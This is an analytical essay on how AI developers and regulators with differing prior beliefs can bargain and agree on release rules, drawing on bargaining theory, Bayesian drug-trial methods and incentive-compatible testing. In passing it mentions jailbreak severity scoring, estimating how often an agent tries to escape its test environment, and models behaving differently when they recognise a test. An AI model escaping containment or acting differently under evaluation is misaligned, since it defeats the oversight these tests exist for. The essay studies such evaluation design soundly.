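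Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, analyses a longer negotiation in which both sides are too optimistic about their bargaining power, which he measures as the chance of getting to make the next offer, and learn about it as they negotiate. He proves that they will settle on a date fixed from the beginning. The delay can be arbitrarily long if they are patient enough, but they settle immediately if they learn slowly enough.

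Without learning, optimism need not cause delay. In an earlier paper, Yildiz proved that players who will stay sufficiently optimistic for long enough agree at once. Roughly, the right to make an offer is valuable only if the other side will accept poor terms. If both sides will keep holding out for good terms, that right is worth little, so optimism about having it gives neither side much reason to wait. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011) adds a third case, in which a nearby deadline makes optimistic players wait until the last possible moment to agree.

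Different priors should cause long delays when both sides expect to see informative evidence during the talks, and the delay should end soon after that evidence arrives. The timing of the Fable 5 dispute fits this prediction, since the government lifted its controls at the end of a joint review. The hours before the directive fit less well, because the government's 90-minute ultimatum did not lead to a last-minute deal. However, Anthropic may not have believed that the deadline was final.

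A joint review would also end a dispute caused by private information, because it lets the two sides share what they know. But the end of such a dispute should be harder to predict than the end of one caused by different priors. In Yildiz's model of learning, both sides know the settlement date from the start. In the usual models of private information, the date depends on facts that only one side knows, because a side with a strong case holds out longer to prove it. Different stakes can cause delay too. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* models an agent who prefers a later or earlier decision than the principal does, and chooses which evidence to gather and disclose with that in mind.

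California's suit against OpenAI may provide a better test than the June talks did. In *Pretrial negotiations under optimism*, Vasserman and Yildiz (2019) study litigants who are each too optimistic about what the judge will decide and who know that public information about the case may arrive before the trial. The litigants settle as soon as that information arrives. Otherwise, they tend to settle either very early or just before the trial, which Vasserman and Yildiz say matches real negotiations. Only about 5% of American cases go to trial, but many settle after long and costly delays.

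If California and OpenAI settled soon after a court made the company hand over its incident records, the settlement would be weak evidence that their priors had differed, because the records would have given the state information it does not have now. A settlement soon after a ruling on a purely legal question would be stronger evidence. Neither side has private facts about what the law means, so the ruling would have removed a difference in how they expected the judge to rule.

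### Whether shared optimism can cause a fight

A directive or a lawsuit is costly for both sides, and they usually end up negotiating anyway, so it is unclear why they don't settle first. Political scientists ask the same question about war, and one popular answer is mutual optimism, the idea that nations fight because each expects to do well. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) argues that rational nations with a common prior cannot go to war for this reason.

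They compare war to a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice might want to play with a 4. But Bob would refuse to play with a 3 or less, so if he is willing to play, her 4 can at best tie, which does not cover the fee. Bob reasons in the same way, so neither plays with a 4. A 5 can then at best tie, so neither plays with a 5 either. That leaves a 6, which can only tie with another 6, so nobody plays.

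Their theorem mainly assumes that war wastes resources, that either side can choose a settlement instead, and that if war comes, it is common knowledge. For war to happen, both sides must expect more from it than from a settlement, whatever each has privately learned. Averaged over the common prior, their chances of winning would have to add up to more than 100%, which is impossible.

When two nations have different priors, mutual optimism can lead to war. If one nation gives itself a 70% chance of winning and the other gives itself 60%, no division of the prize can satisfy both unless their combined losses from fighting would be at least 30% of the prize's value. Fey and Ramsay say their result extends to priors that are not common, but it covers only priors that differ in limited ways. They concede that some pairs of priors may lead to war if the priors differ for reasons other than information.

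Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that optimism can cause war even with a common prior, because it leads people to take risks in bargaining. In their model, one side makes a final offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer would satisfy either kind of opponent, while a smaller one keeps more for the side making it if the opponent is weak but leads to war if the opponent is strong.

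In a regulatory version of this model, an official decides how much to demand of a company. If they fight, a later review will vindicate a company with good safeguards 75% of the time and one with poor safeguards 25% of the time, and the fight will cost each side a tenth of what is at stake. The official does better with the harsh demand as long as the probability that the safeguards are good is below

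(0.75 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 71%.

An official could therefore think that the company is probably right, and still make a demand that it will refuse if it is right.

Slantchev and Tarar also object to the assumption that either side can always choose a settlement, because it would allow one nation to impose peace on another that would rather fight. They show that if a satisfied nation could always stop a war by making another offer, it would never need to concede anything.

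In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), Fey and Ramsay reply that Slantchev and Tarar define the first nation as optimistic exactly when it makes the risky offer, so the link between optimism and war is true by definition. Oddly, once the first nation is making risky offers, the chance of war in the model falls as that nation becomes more optimistic, meaning that it thinks a strong opponent is less likely. The exact link also disappears if the first nation has even a tiny amount of private information. Fey and Ramsay conclude that relatively strong nations run risks to show their strength, even when both sides are almost completely pessimistic.

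The two explanations imply different responses to a refusal. In the simplest version of Slantchev and Tarar's model, a refusal shows that the opponent is strong, so the side that made the offer would like to make a better one. If the two sides openly have different priors, a refusal is unsurprising and gives neither side a reason to soften its position. In June, officials responded to Anthropic's refusal with a directive, so they evidently did not take it as a sign that the company's safeguards were good.

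That looks more like different priors, but private information can produce the same behaviour in more complex models. Slantchev and Tarar show that with three kinds of opponent, a refusal may leave the other side confident enough to make another harsh demand. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, gives another reason why a refusal may not persuade. An enemy cannot tell whether a nation is eager to fight because it has good intelligence or because it cares a great deal about the outcome. In July 1914, he argues, Russian officials doubted that they would win but preferred war anyway. Regulators could likewise attribute a company's refusal to the revenue at risk, and the company could attribute the regulators' threat to their fear of blame. Both would then learn little from each other's firmness, even with a common prior.

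### Letting the developer try its own approach

If argument and tests have failed, a regulator may still be able to persuade a developer by letting it try its preferred approach. *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch, 2016) models a principal and an agent who share a goal but disagree about which policy will achieve it. The principal often defers to the agent, because an agent who believes in a policy works harder at it, which makes the outcome better evidence of whether the policy was right. In an article for a general audience, Hirsch calls this strategy "persuading through failure".

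Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model is unsafe to release with the developer's preferred safeguards, and the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance. In a limited trial, an unsafe model would cause a visible incident half the time. A safe one would cause an incident only 2% of the time, because the developer would run its own safeguards carefully. An incident would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 25 and raise the developer's probability from 2% to 33.8%.

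Suppose the regulator insists on safeguards that the developer thinks are pointless and runs carelessly, so that even a safe model causes an incident 25% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, and an incident raises the developer's probability that the model is unsafe to just 3.9%. The developer could reasonably blame the regulator's rules for the incident, which it couldn't do if the regulator had deferred.

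The strategy works only if the failure is small enough to recover from. In the earlier example, a regulator gained 1 from releasing a safe model and lost 19 from releasing a dangerous one. With a 20% prior, it would expect to lose 3.0 from a full release and 0.30 from a trial at a tenth of the scale. It gives an incident a probability of 11.6%, so the trial is worthwhile if the regulator values the developer's change of mind at more than about 2.6 (0.30 / 0.116).

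If the harm cannot be limited because the first failure is as bad as a full release, the change of mind would have to be worth about 26, which is more than the harm of 19 that the regulator is trying to prevent. If the failure is severe enough, there may also be no later releases for the developer to handle more carefully.

Regulators may also allow a trial for worse reasons. In *Machiavellian Experimentation* (Xie and Xie, 2015), decision makers who oppose a new policy agree to try it because they are confident that it will fail and increase their political power. A sceptical official might likewise allow a release, expecting an incident that would justify stricter rules. That official would have little interest in keeping the failure small.

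In June 2026, American officials allowed limited releases of Mythos 5 to some US organisations and of GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers. Any cautious regulator might do this, with or without a common prior, because a small release provides evidence at a lower risk. Officials' expectations would distinguish Hirsch's explanation. A regulator that defers because the developer has private information expects the trial to go well, while one trying to persuade through failure thinks the developer is probably wrong. Officials could record their forecasts when they give permission, but none have published any.

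The Hugging Face break-in shows how a failure may persuade a developer, although no regulator had planned it as an experiment. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, but it also described the problem as one that every major lab shared, so it is unclear how much the incident changed what the company believed about its own approach.

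## Rules that can work when priors differ

A developer who thinks a model is 2% likely to be dangerous and a regulator who thinks it is 20% likely can agree on what should follow from a test, even if they still disagree about the risk. Suppose both want to hold back any model they consider more than 5% likely to be dangerous, so at first they disagree about releasing this one. They run the test from the earlier examples twice, and both accept that it flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

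| Results | Developer's probability of danger | Regulator's probability of danger | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | 0.1% | 1.2% | Both want to release |
| One flag, one clean | 3.5% | 30.8% | Only the developer wants to release |
| Two flags | 56.6% | 94.1% | Both want to hold back |

The developer and the regulator can both accept a rule to release the model after two clean test results and hold it back after two flags. The rule leaves only a mixed result unsettled, and each side puts the chance of that at about one in five. They have to pay for the tests and accept some delay, and the rule works only if they agree on the test's error rates.

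### Consequences fixed before the test

UK AISI and OpenAI had a published definition to apply to GPT-6 Astra, which probably made it easier for them to agree than it was for Anthropic and US officials in June.

An optimistic developer may also expect to lose little from a strict rule if it accepts the rule beforehand. The developer in the example thinks a flag is about half as likely as the regulator does, so it expects to lose about half as much by promising to withdraw a flagged model as the regulator would expect it to lose.

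A threshold also needs a consequence. The Critical rating did not by itself stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Even with an agreed threshold, the two sides may read a test differently. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review them. For an existing model, there are three main assumptions:

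1. The testers have considered every important way the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test task could not do the dangerous task either.
3. The testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Forecasts about future models need more assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does.

How much a clean test result should reassure each side depends on how likely it thinks the test is to detect a dangerous ability. Suppose both sides start with a 20% probability that a model has such an ability, and the test never flags a safe model. If the developer assumes the test detects the ability 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to 1.2%. If the regulator assumes 50%, a clean result lowers it only to 11.1%. Declaring both detection rates before the test would reveal this gap before either side knew which rate would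 help its case.

Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a company could not justify its assumptions. They also think that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. Applied strictly, their rule would stop much frontier development, which would decide the dispute in favour of the more worried side. A milder rule could require companies to declare their assumptions but leave the decision to a regulator, whose own prior would then influence the outcome.

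### A severity scale for jailbreaks

When the Fable 5 controls ended, Anthropic proposed that companies score each jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
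4. Discoverability: how easily someone could obtain the technique.

People can assign these scores without estimating the probability that the model is dangerous. The scale still might not have settled the dispute over Amazon's report. The report would score low on capability gain because eight other models reproduced the exploit. But Anthropic had told officials that the bypass was fairly simple, which would tend to raise the scores for ease and discoverability, and the proposal contains no formula for combining the four scores. The breadth score would depend on how far anyone had pushed the technique, which was already unclear in June.

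The first criterion also uses Anthropic's comparison with other models rather than the one officials made in June. Companies are drafting the scale, so officials may want a say in it before they rely on it.

Anthropic promised to start deploying fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, but its proposal does not include one.

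### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

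*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under California's law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach suits a field where people's priors differ, because it produces evidence before anyone has to agree on a policy. But Singer and colleagues think California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Without one, the state can more easily check whether a company followed its policy than judge the danger itself.

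SB 53 leaves the first interpretation of a test to the developer. The developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can penalise materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer with a 2% prior could honestly report a low risk, and an official with a 20% prior could reject that assessment. A court would then have to decide whether the developer's view was reasonable.

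The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. These companies must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under a voluntary code of practice, they should also define risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a safety margin.

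The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", it can ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that does not comply. The Commission therefore makes the final decision, subject to the courts, but the law gives no formula for when a concern is serious enough. If the developer and the Commission have different priors, the Commission's prior will usually prevail.

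### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors in drug trials

Medical statisticians have a method for trials that have to convince people with different priors. In 1994 David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar proposed analysing the same trial with several priors. A sceptical prior centres on the drug having no effect and allows only a small chance of a large benefit. An enthusiastic prior centres on the benefit that the researchers hope for and allows only a small chance of no benefit. Researchers stop a trial early for success only if the results would convince someone with the sceptical prior, and give up on the drug only if the results would discourage someone with the enthusiastic prior.

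The rule with two tests works the same way, with the regulator as the sceptic about safety and the developer as the enthusiast. If a clean result and then a flag leave them divided, they can keep testing. One more flag would raise the developer's risk estimate to 22.5%, and two more clean results would lower the regulator's to 2.1%.

This may never end if some dangerous models pass every test, as in the earlier example of a regulator whose probability could never fall below 7.0%.

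The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices since 2010. Its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, covers drugs. The draft says that a sceptical prior may be appropriate if several closely related drugs have failed, though this has not been standard practice. Most of the draft concerns a single prior, which the company should specify and justify before the trial. The FDA tells companies to allow time to agree on this prior with the agency.

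The company should also show that it did not build the prior from only the most favourable studies, and simulate what would happen if the trial contradicted the prior. Expressing the prior's influence as an equivalent number of patients is a further safeguard, because it shows how much of the conclusion comes from the trial.

A trial then succeeds if the posterior probability of a sufficient benefit exceeds some level c. The FDA describes several ways to choose c:

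- The company can set c so that an ineffective drug would succeed at most 2.5% of the time. This controls false approvals even if the FDA does not share the prior.
- If both sides consider the prior accurate, they can take the posterior at face value and decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable.
- They can weigh the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

The first method would be attractive for AI. Suppose a test passes 2.5% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. A pass lowers the regulator's probability of danger from 20% to 0.7% and the developer's from 2% to 0.06%, so their different priors no longer affect the decision. But nobody knows what share of dangerous AI models would pass a given evaluation, whereas drug researchers can calculate how often an ineffective drug would succeed by chance.

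The FDA draft's advice on children's trials also applies to new versions of an AI model. If researchers gave full weight to earlier results from adults, a drug could meet the usual standard before any child had taken it, so the FDA often expects them to give those results less weight. A developer that bases its prior for a new model on clean tests of the previous one should also give those tests less weight.

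Agreeing on a prior takes work. RAPS, a society for medical regulation professionals, reports that the American drug industry's trade association praised the draft but asked the FDA to limit the burden of specifying and documenting everything. Drug development takes years, so a few months of discussion may be acceptable. By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September.

### Agreeing on part of a prior

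Two sides that cannot agree on a full prior may still agree on one statement about it. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessing software in nuclear plants and self-driving cars, starts from such a statement. Of all the priors that fit the statement, it uses the one that gives the least reassuring posterior.

Suppose a developer and a regulator want to know how often an AI agent tries to escape from its test environment. The developer is 95% confident that the agent tries in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks, and the regulator is 60% confident of this. Both can accept a confidence of "at least 60%", though they agree on nothing else about their priors. The regulator will permit a release once it is 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

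For n tasks without an attempt, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that the lowest possible confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Here θ is the shared 60%, ε is 1 in 100,000 and p is 1 in 1,000. The least reassuring prior puts the other 40% on rates just above 1 in 1,000, because those are the unacceptable rates that are hardest to rule out with a clean record. The odds that the agent is acceptable start at 60 to 40 and must reach 95 to 5, so the record must provide a likelihood ratio of 12.7 in the agent's favour.

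| Shared confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Tasks needed without an attempt |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 750 |
| 60% | about 2,560 |
| 10% | about 5,190 |

After 2,560 such tasks, the regulator is at least 95% confident and the developer is at least 99.6% confident. Their posteriors still differ, but both meet the requirement.

Zhao and colleagues compare the method with a RAND study of self-driving cars. RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. Under the method, assessors who are already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers need 69 million miles, while assessors who are 10% confident need 476 million.

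The method cannot support a claim stricter than the agreed statement. If the regulator asked for a rate of 1 in a million, no number of clean tasks would be enough, because the agreed statement is consistent with a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000.

Software updates are a further problem. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and its maker then updates the software. If the assessors are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, they need another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% sure, they need 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Developers update AI models often, and officials are unlikely to be 99% sure that each change is harmless.

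The two sides must also agree on exactly what they want to claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be for another. They also cite work showing that even slight dependence between successive failures can change the answer a great deal. The formula assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests, which may be false if it recognises that it is being tested.

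Evidence from real use would help with this. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which a maker starts with a small deployment and expands it as its record of safe operation grows.

### Making unsafe applications unprofitable

A regulator can also design a test so that a company's decision to take it is informative. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million on the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested twenty ineffective drugs for every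 effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

Bates and colleagues therefore suggest limiting a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence, so that no company can expect to profit from a product it knows is bad. Suppose an AI evaluation costs $10 million and a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing. A pass could earn a limited release worth at most $200 million, since 5% of that is $10 million, the cost of the evaluation. If the model had to pass two independent evaluations for the same total cost, the release could be worth up to $4 billion, since a dangerous model would have only a 0.25% chance of passing both.

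This deters a bluffing company, but a developer that sincerely starts at 2% isn't bluffing. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, consider a company that does not know whether its product is good but has a private prior. In AI terms, let C be the cost of the test, R the value of approval and τ the largest share of dangerous models that would pass. The company applies only if it thinks its chance of passing is at least C/R. Its chance of passing with a dangerous model is at most τ. Hence

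probability of danger, given a pass ≤ τ × R/C.

The regulator can calculate this limit without a prior, but the limit holds under the company's prior, so an overconfident company could be wrong about it. Bates and colleagues prove a similar limit for approvals across a whole group of companies, whatever the companies believe, as long as the group would not lose money on average, given the true chances of passing. This result is less reassuring for frontier AI, which has few developers and whose investors may fund losses for years.

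The sums involved are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a release is worth $10 billion and the evaluation costs $10 million. To keep the limit at 5%, the evaluation could pass at most 1 in 20,000 dangerous models. The billions spent on training don't count toward the cost of applying, because the company has already spent them when it decides whether to apply. If a fee raised that cost to $1 billion, the evaluation could pass up to 1 in 200.

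Later work makes this approach more flexible. *Truthful and Admissible Principal-Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) mentions menus of contracts where an applicant's choice reveals its prior, at least when there are only two possible states, such as safe and dangerous. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that change as results arrive, which is how people usually search for jailbreaks.

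### Choosing tests by lottery

An official who distrusts a developer's judgement may also distrust its choice of tests. *A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) studies an experimenter who has her own prior but must also satisfy a hostile audience whose members hold different priors. If she cared only about her own beliefs, or if everyone in the audience shared one prior, she would never need to randomise, because some non-random experiment would be at least as good as a randomised one.

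When developers and regulators have different priors, either side can object that a fixed design missed the cases that mattered. Choosing cases at random answers all such objections at once. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from a standard randomised trial shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while that from any fixed design does not.

Suppose a developer and a regulator agree on a pool of 10,000 tasks, and the model would misbehave in 100 of them. If the developer chooses 500 tasks to test, the regulator can suspect it of avoiding all 100. If the 500 are drawn at random, the chance of missing all 100 is about 0.6%, whatever anyone believed about which tasks were risky.

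The developer might want to redraw the sample if, for example, it contained too few tasks in Spanish. Banerjee and colleagues find that a moderate number of redraws does little harm. Even if the developer can choose among ten draws, the chance that its chosen sample misses every bad task is still at most about 6%. If the developer kept redrawing until the sample was perfect, it would in effect be choosing the tasks itself.

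Randomising is less useful when tests are few and expensive. With only 12 runs for each Astra model, for example, it made sense for UK AISI to choose a revealing test deliberately. A lottery also cannot reveal dangers outside the agreed pool, so the two sides may argue about what belongs in it.

### Whose beliefs should count

A government that has to decide for everyone needs a way to judge outcomes when people's beliefs conflict. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) illustrates the problem with two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow contains natural down. Each is 90% sure he is right. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner must replace it for $50, so each expects to gain $35. But together they are certain to lose $50.

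Brunnermeier and colleagues call an outcome inefficient if it is inefficient under each person's beliefs and under every weighted average of those beliefs. The bet is inefficient by this criterion. But suppose destroying a poisonous pillow were worth $100 to society, and one of the economists thought the pillow was probably poisonous. The bet would then be good under his beliefs and bad under the other's, so the criterion would not determine whether it was efficient.

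Some delays in negotiation resemble the first bet. If a test result affects only how a developer and a government divide the gains, waiting for it makes them worse off together, whichever single belief is used to evaluate the outcome. If the result might also stop the release of a dangerous model, the value of waiting depends on how likely the danger is, and the criterion may not settle whether the delay is worthwhile.

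For the release decision itself, where releasing a safe model gains 1 and releasing a dangerous one loses 19, the criterion favours release after two clean results and holding back after two flags. It favours neither option after a mixed result, which is the case that divided the two sides at the start.

Brunnermeier and colleagues designed the criterion for beliefs distorted by bad reasoning, and explicitly excluded differences that come only from priors. A government could still use it, since officials often can't tell whether a disagreement comes from bad reasoning or different priors. But if both priors are reasonable, officials have less justification for overruling a bargain that both sides want.

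The public's prior may differ from both the developer's and the regulator's. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, imagine a town whose citizens wrongly believe that their water is contaminated. A populist official, who acts on the citizens' beliefs, may pay to clean it. A paternalistic official, who acts on his own beliefs, may do the same because he has to consider how worried citizens behave. Suppose each citizen spends $30 a year on bottled water, and a cleanup would cost each of them $20 a year. If the cleanup persuaded them to drink tap water again, each would save $10 a year, even though the water was already safe.

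An official who thought Fable 5 was safe could therefore still have favoured Anthropic's new classifier if hospitals and banks were avoiding the model out of fear. The official would have to weigh the benefit of hospitals and banks using the model again against the extra harmless requests the classifier blocks.

### Whether rules only move the dispute to the threshold

All these rules require someone to choose a number, and critics can object that two sides with different priors will simply fight about that instead. The objection has a precise form. A party with a 5% decision threshold wants to hold a model back when the likelihood ratio of the combined evidence exceeds

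threshold odds / prior odds.

This cutoff is 2.58 for the developer with a 2% prior and 0.21 for the regulator with a 20% prior. The developer's cutoff is 12.25 times the regulator's, which is also the ratio between their prior odds, so arguing about cutoffs instead of priors leaves the disagreement just as large.

But the new argument takes place before the tests, and it matters only for evidence that falls between the two cutoffs, such as the mixed result, with its likelihood ratio of 1.78. With the stakes of 1 and 19, a rule that holds the model back after a mixed result raises the developer's expected loss by only 0.055, by its own estimate. A rule that releases the model raises the regulator's expected loss by 1.07, by the regulator's estimate. The developer could accept the first rule in exchange for something it values more, such as a guaranteed date for the decision.

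Such a bargain is worth little if either side can abandon it after seeing the result. Under SB 53 a developer can rewrite its own thresholds, and a voluntary American agreement would not by itself stop the Commerce Department from sending another licence letter.
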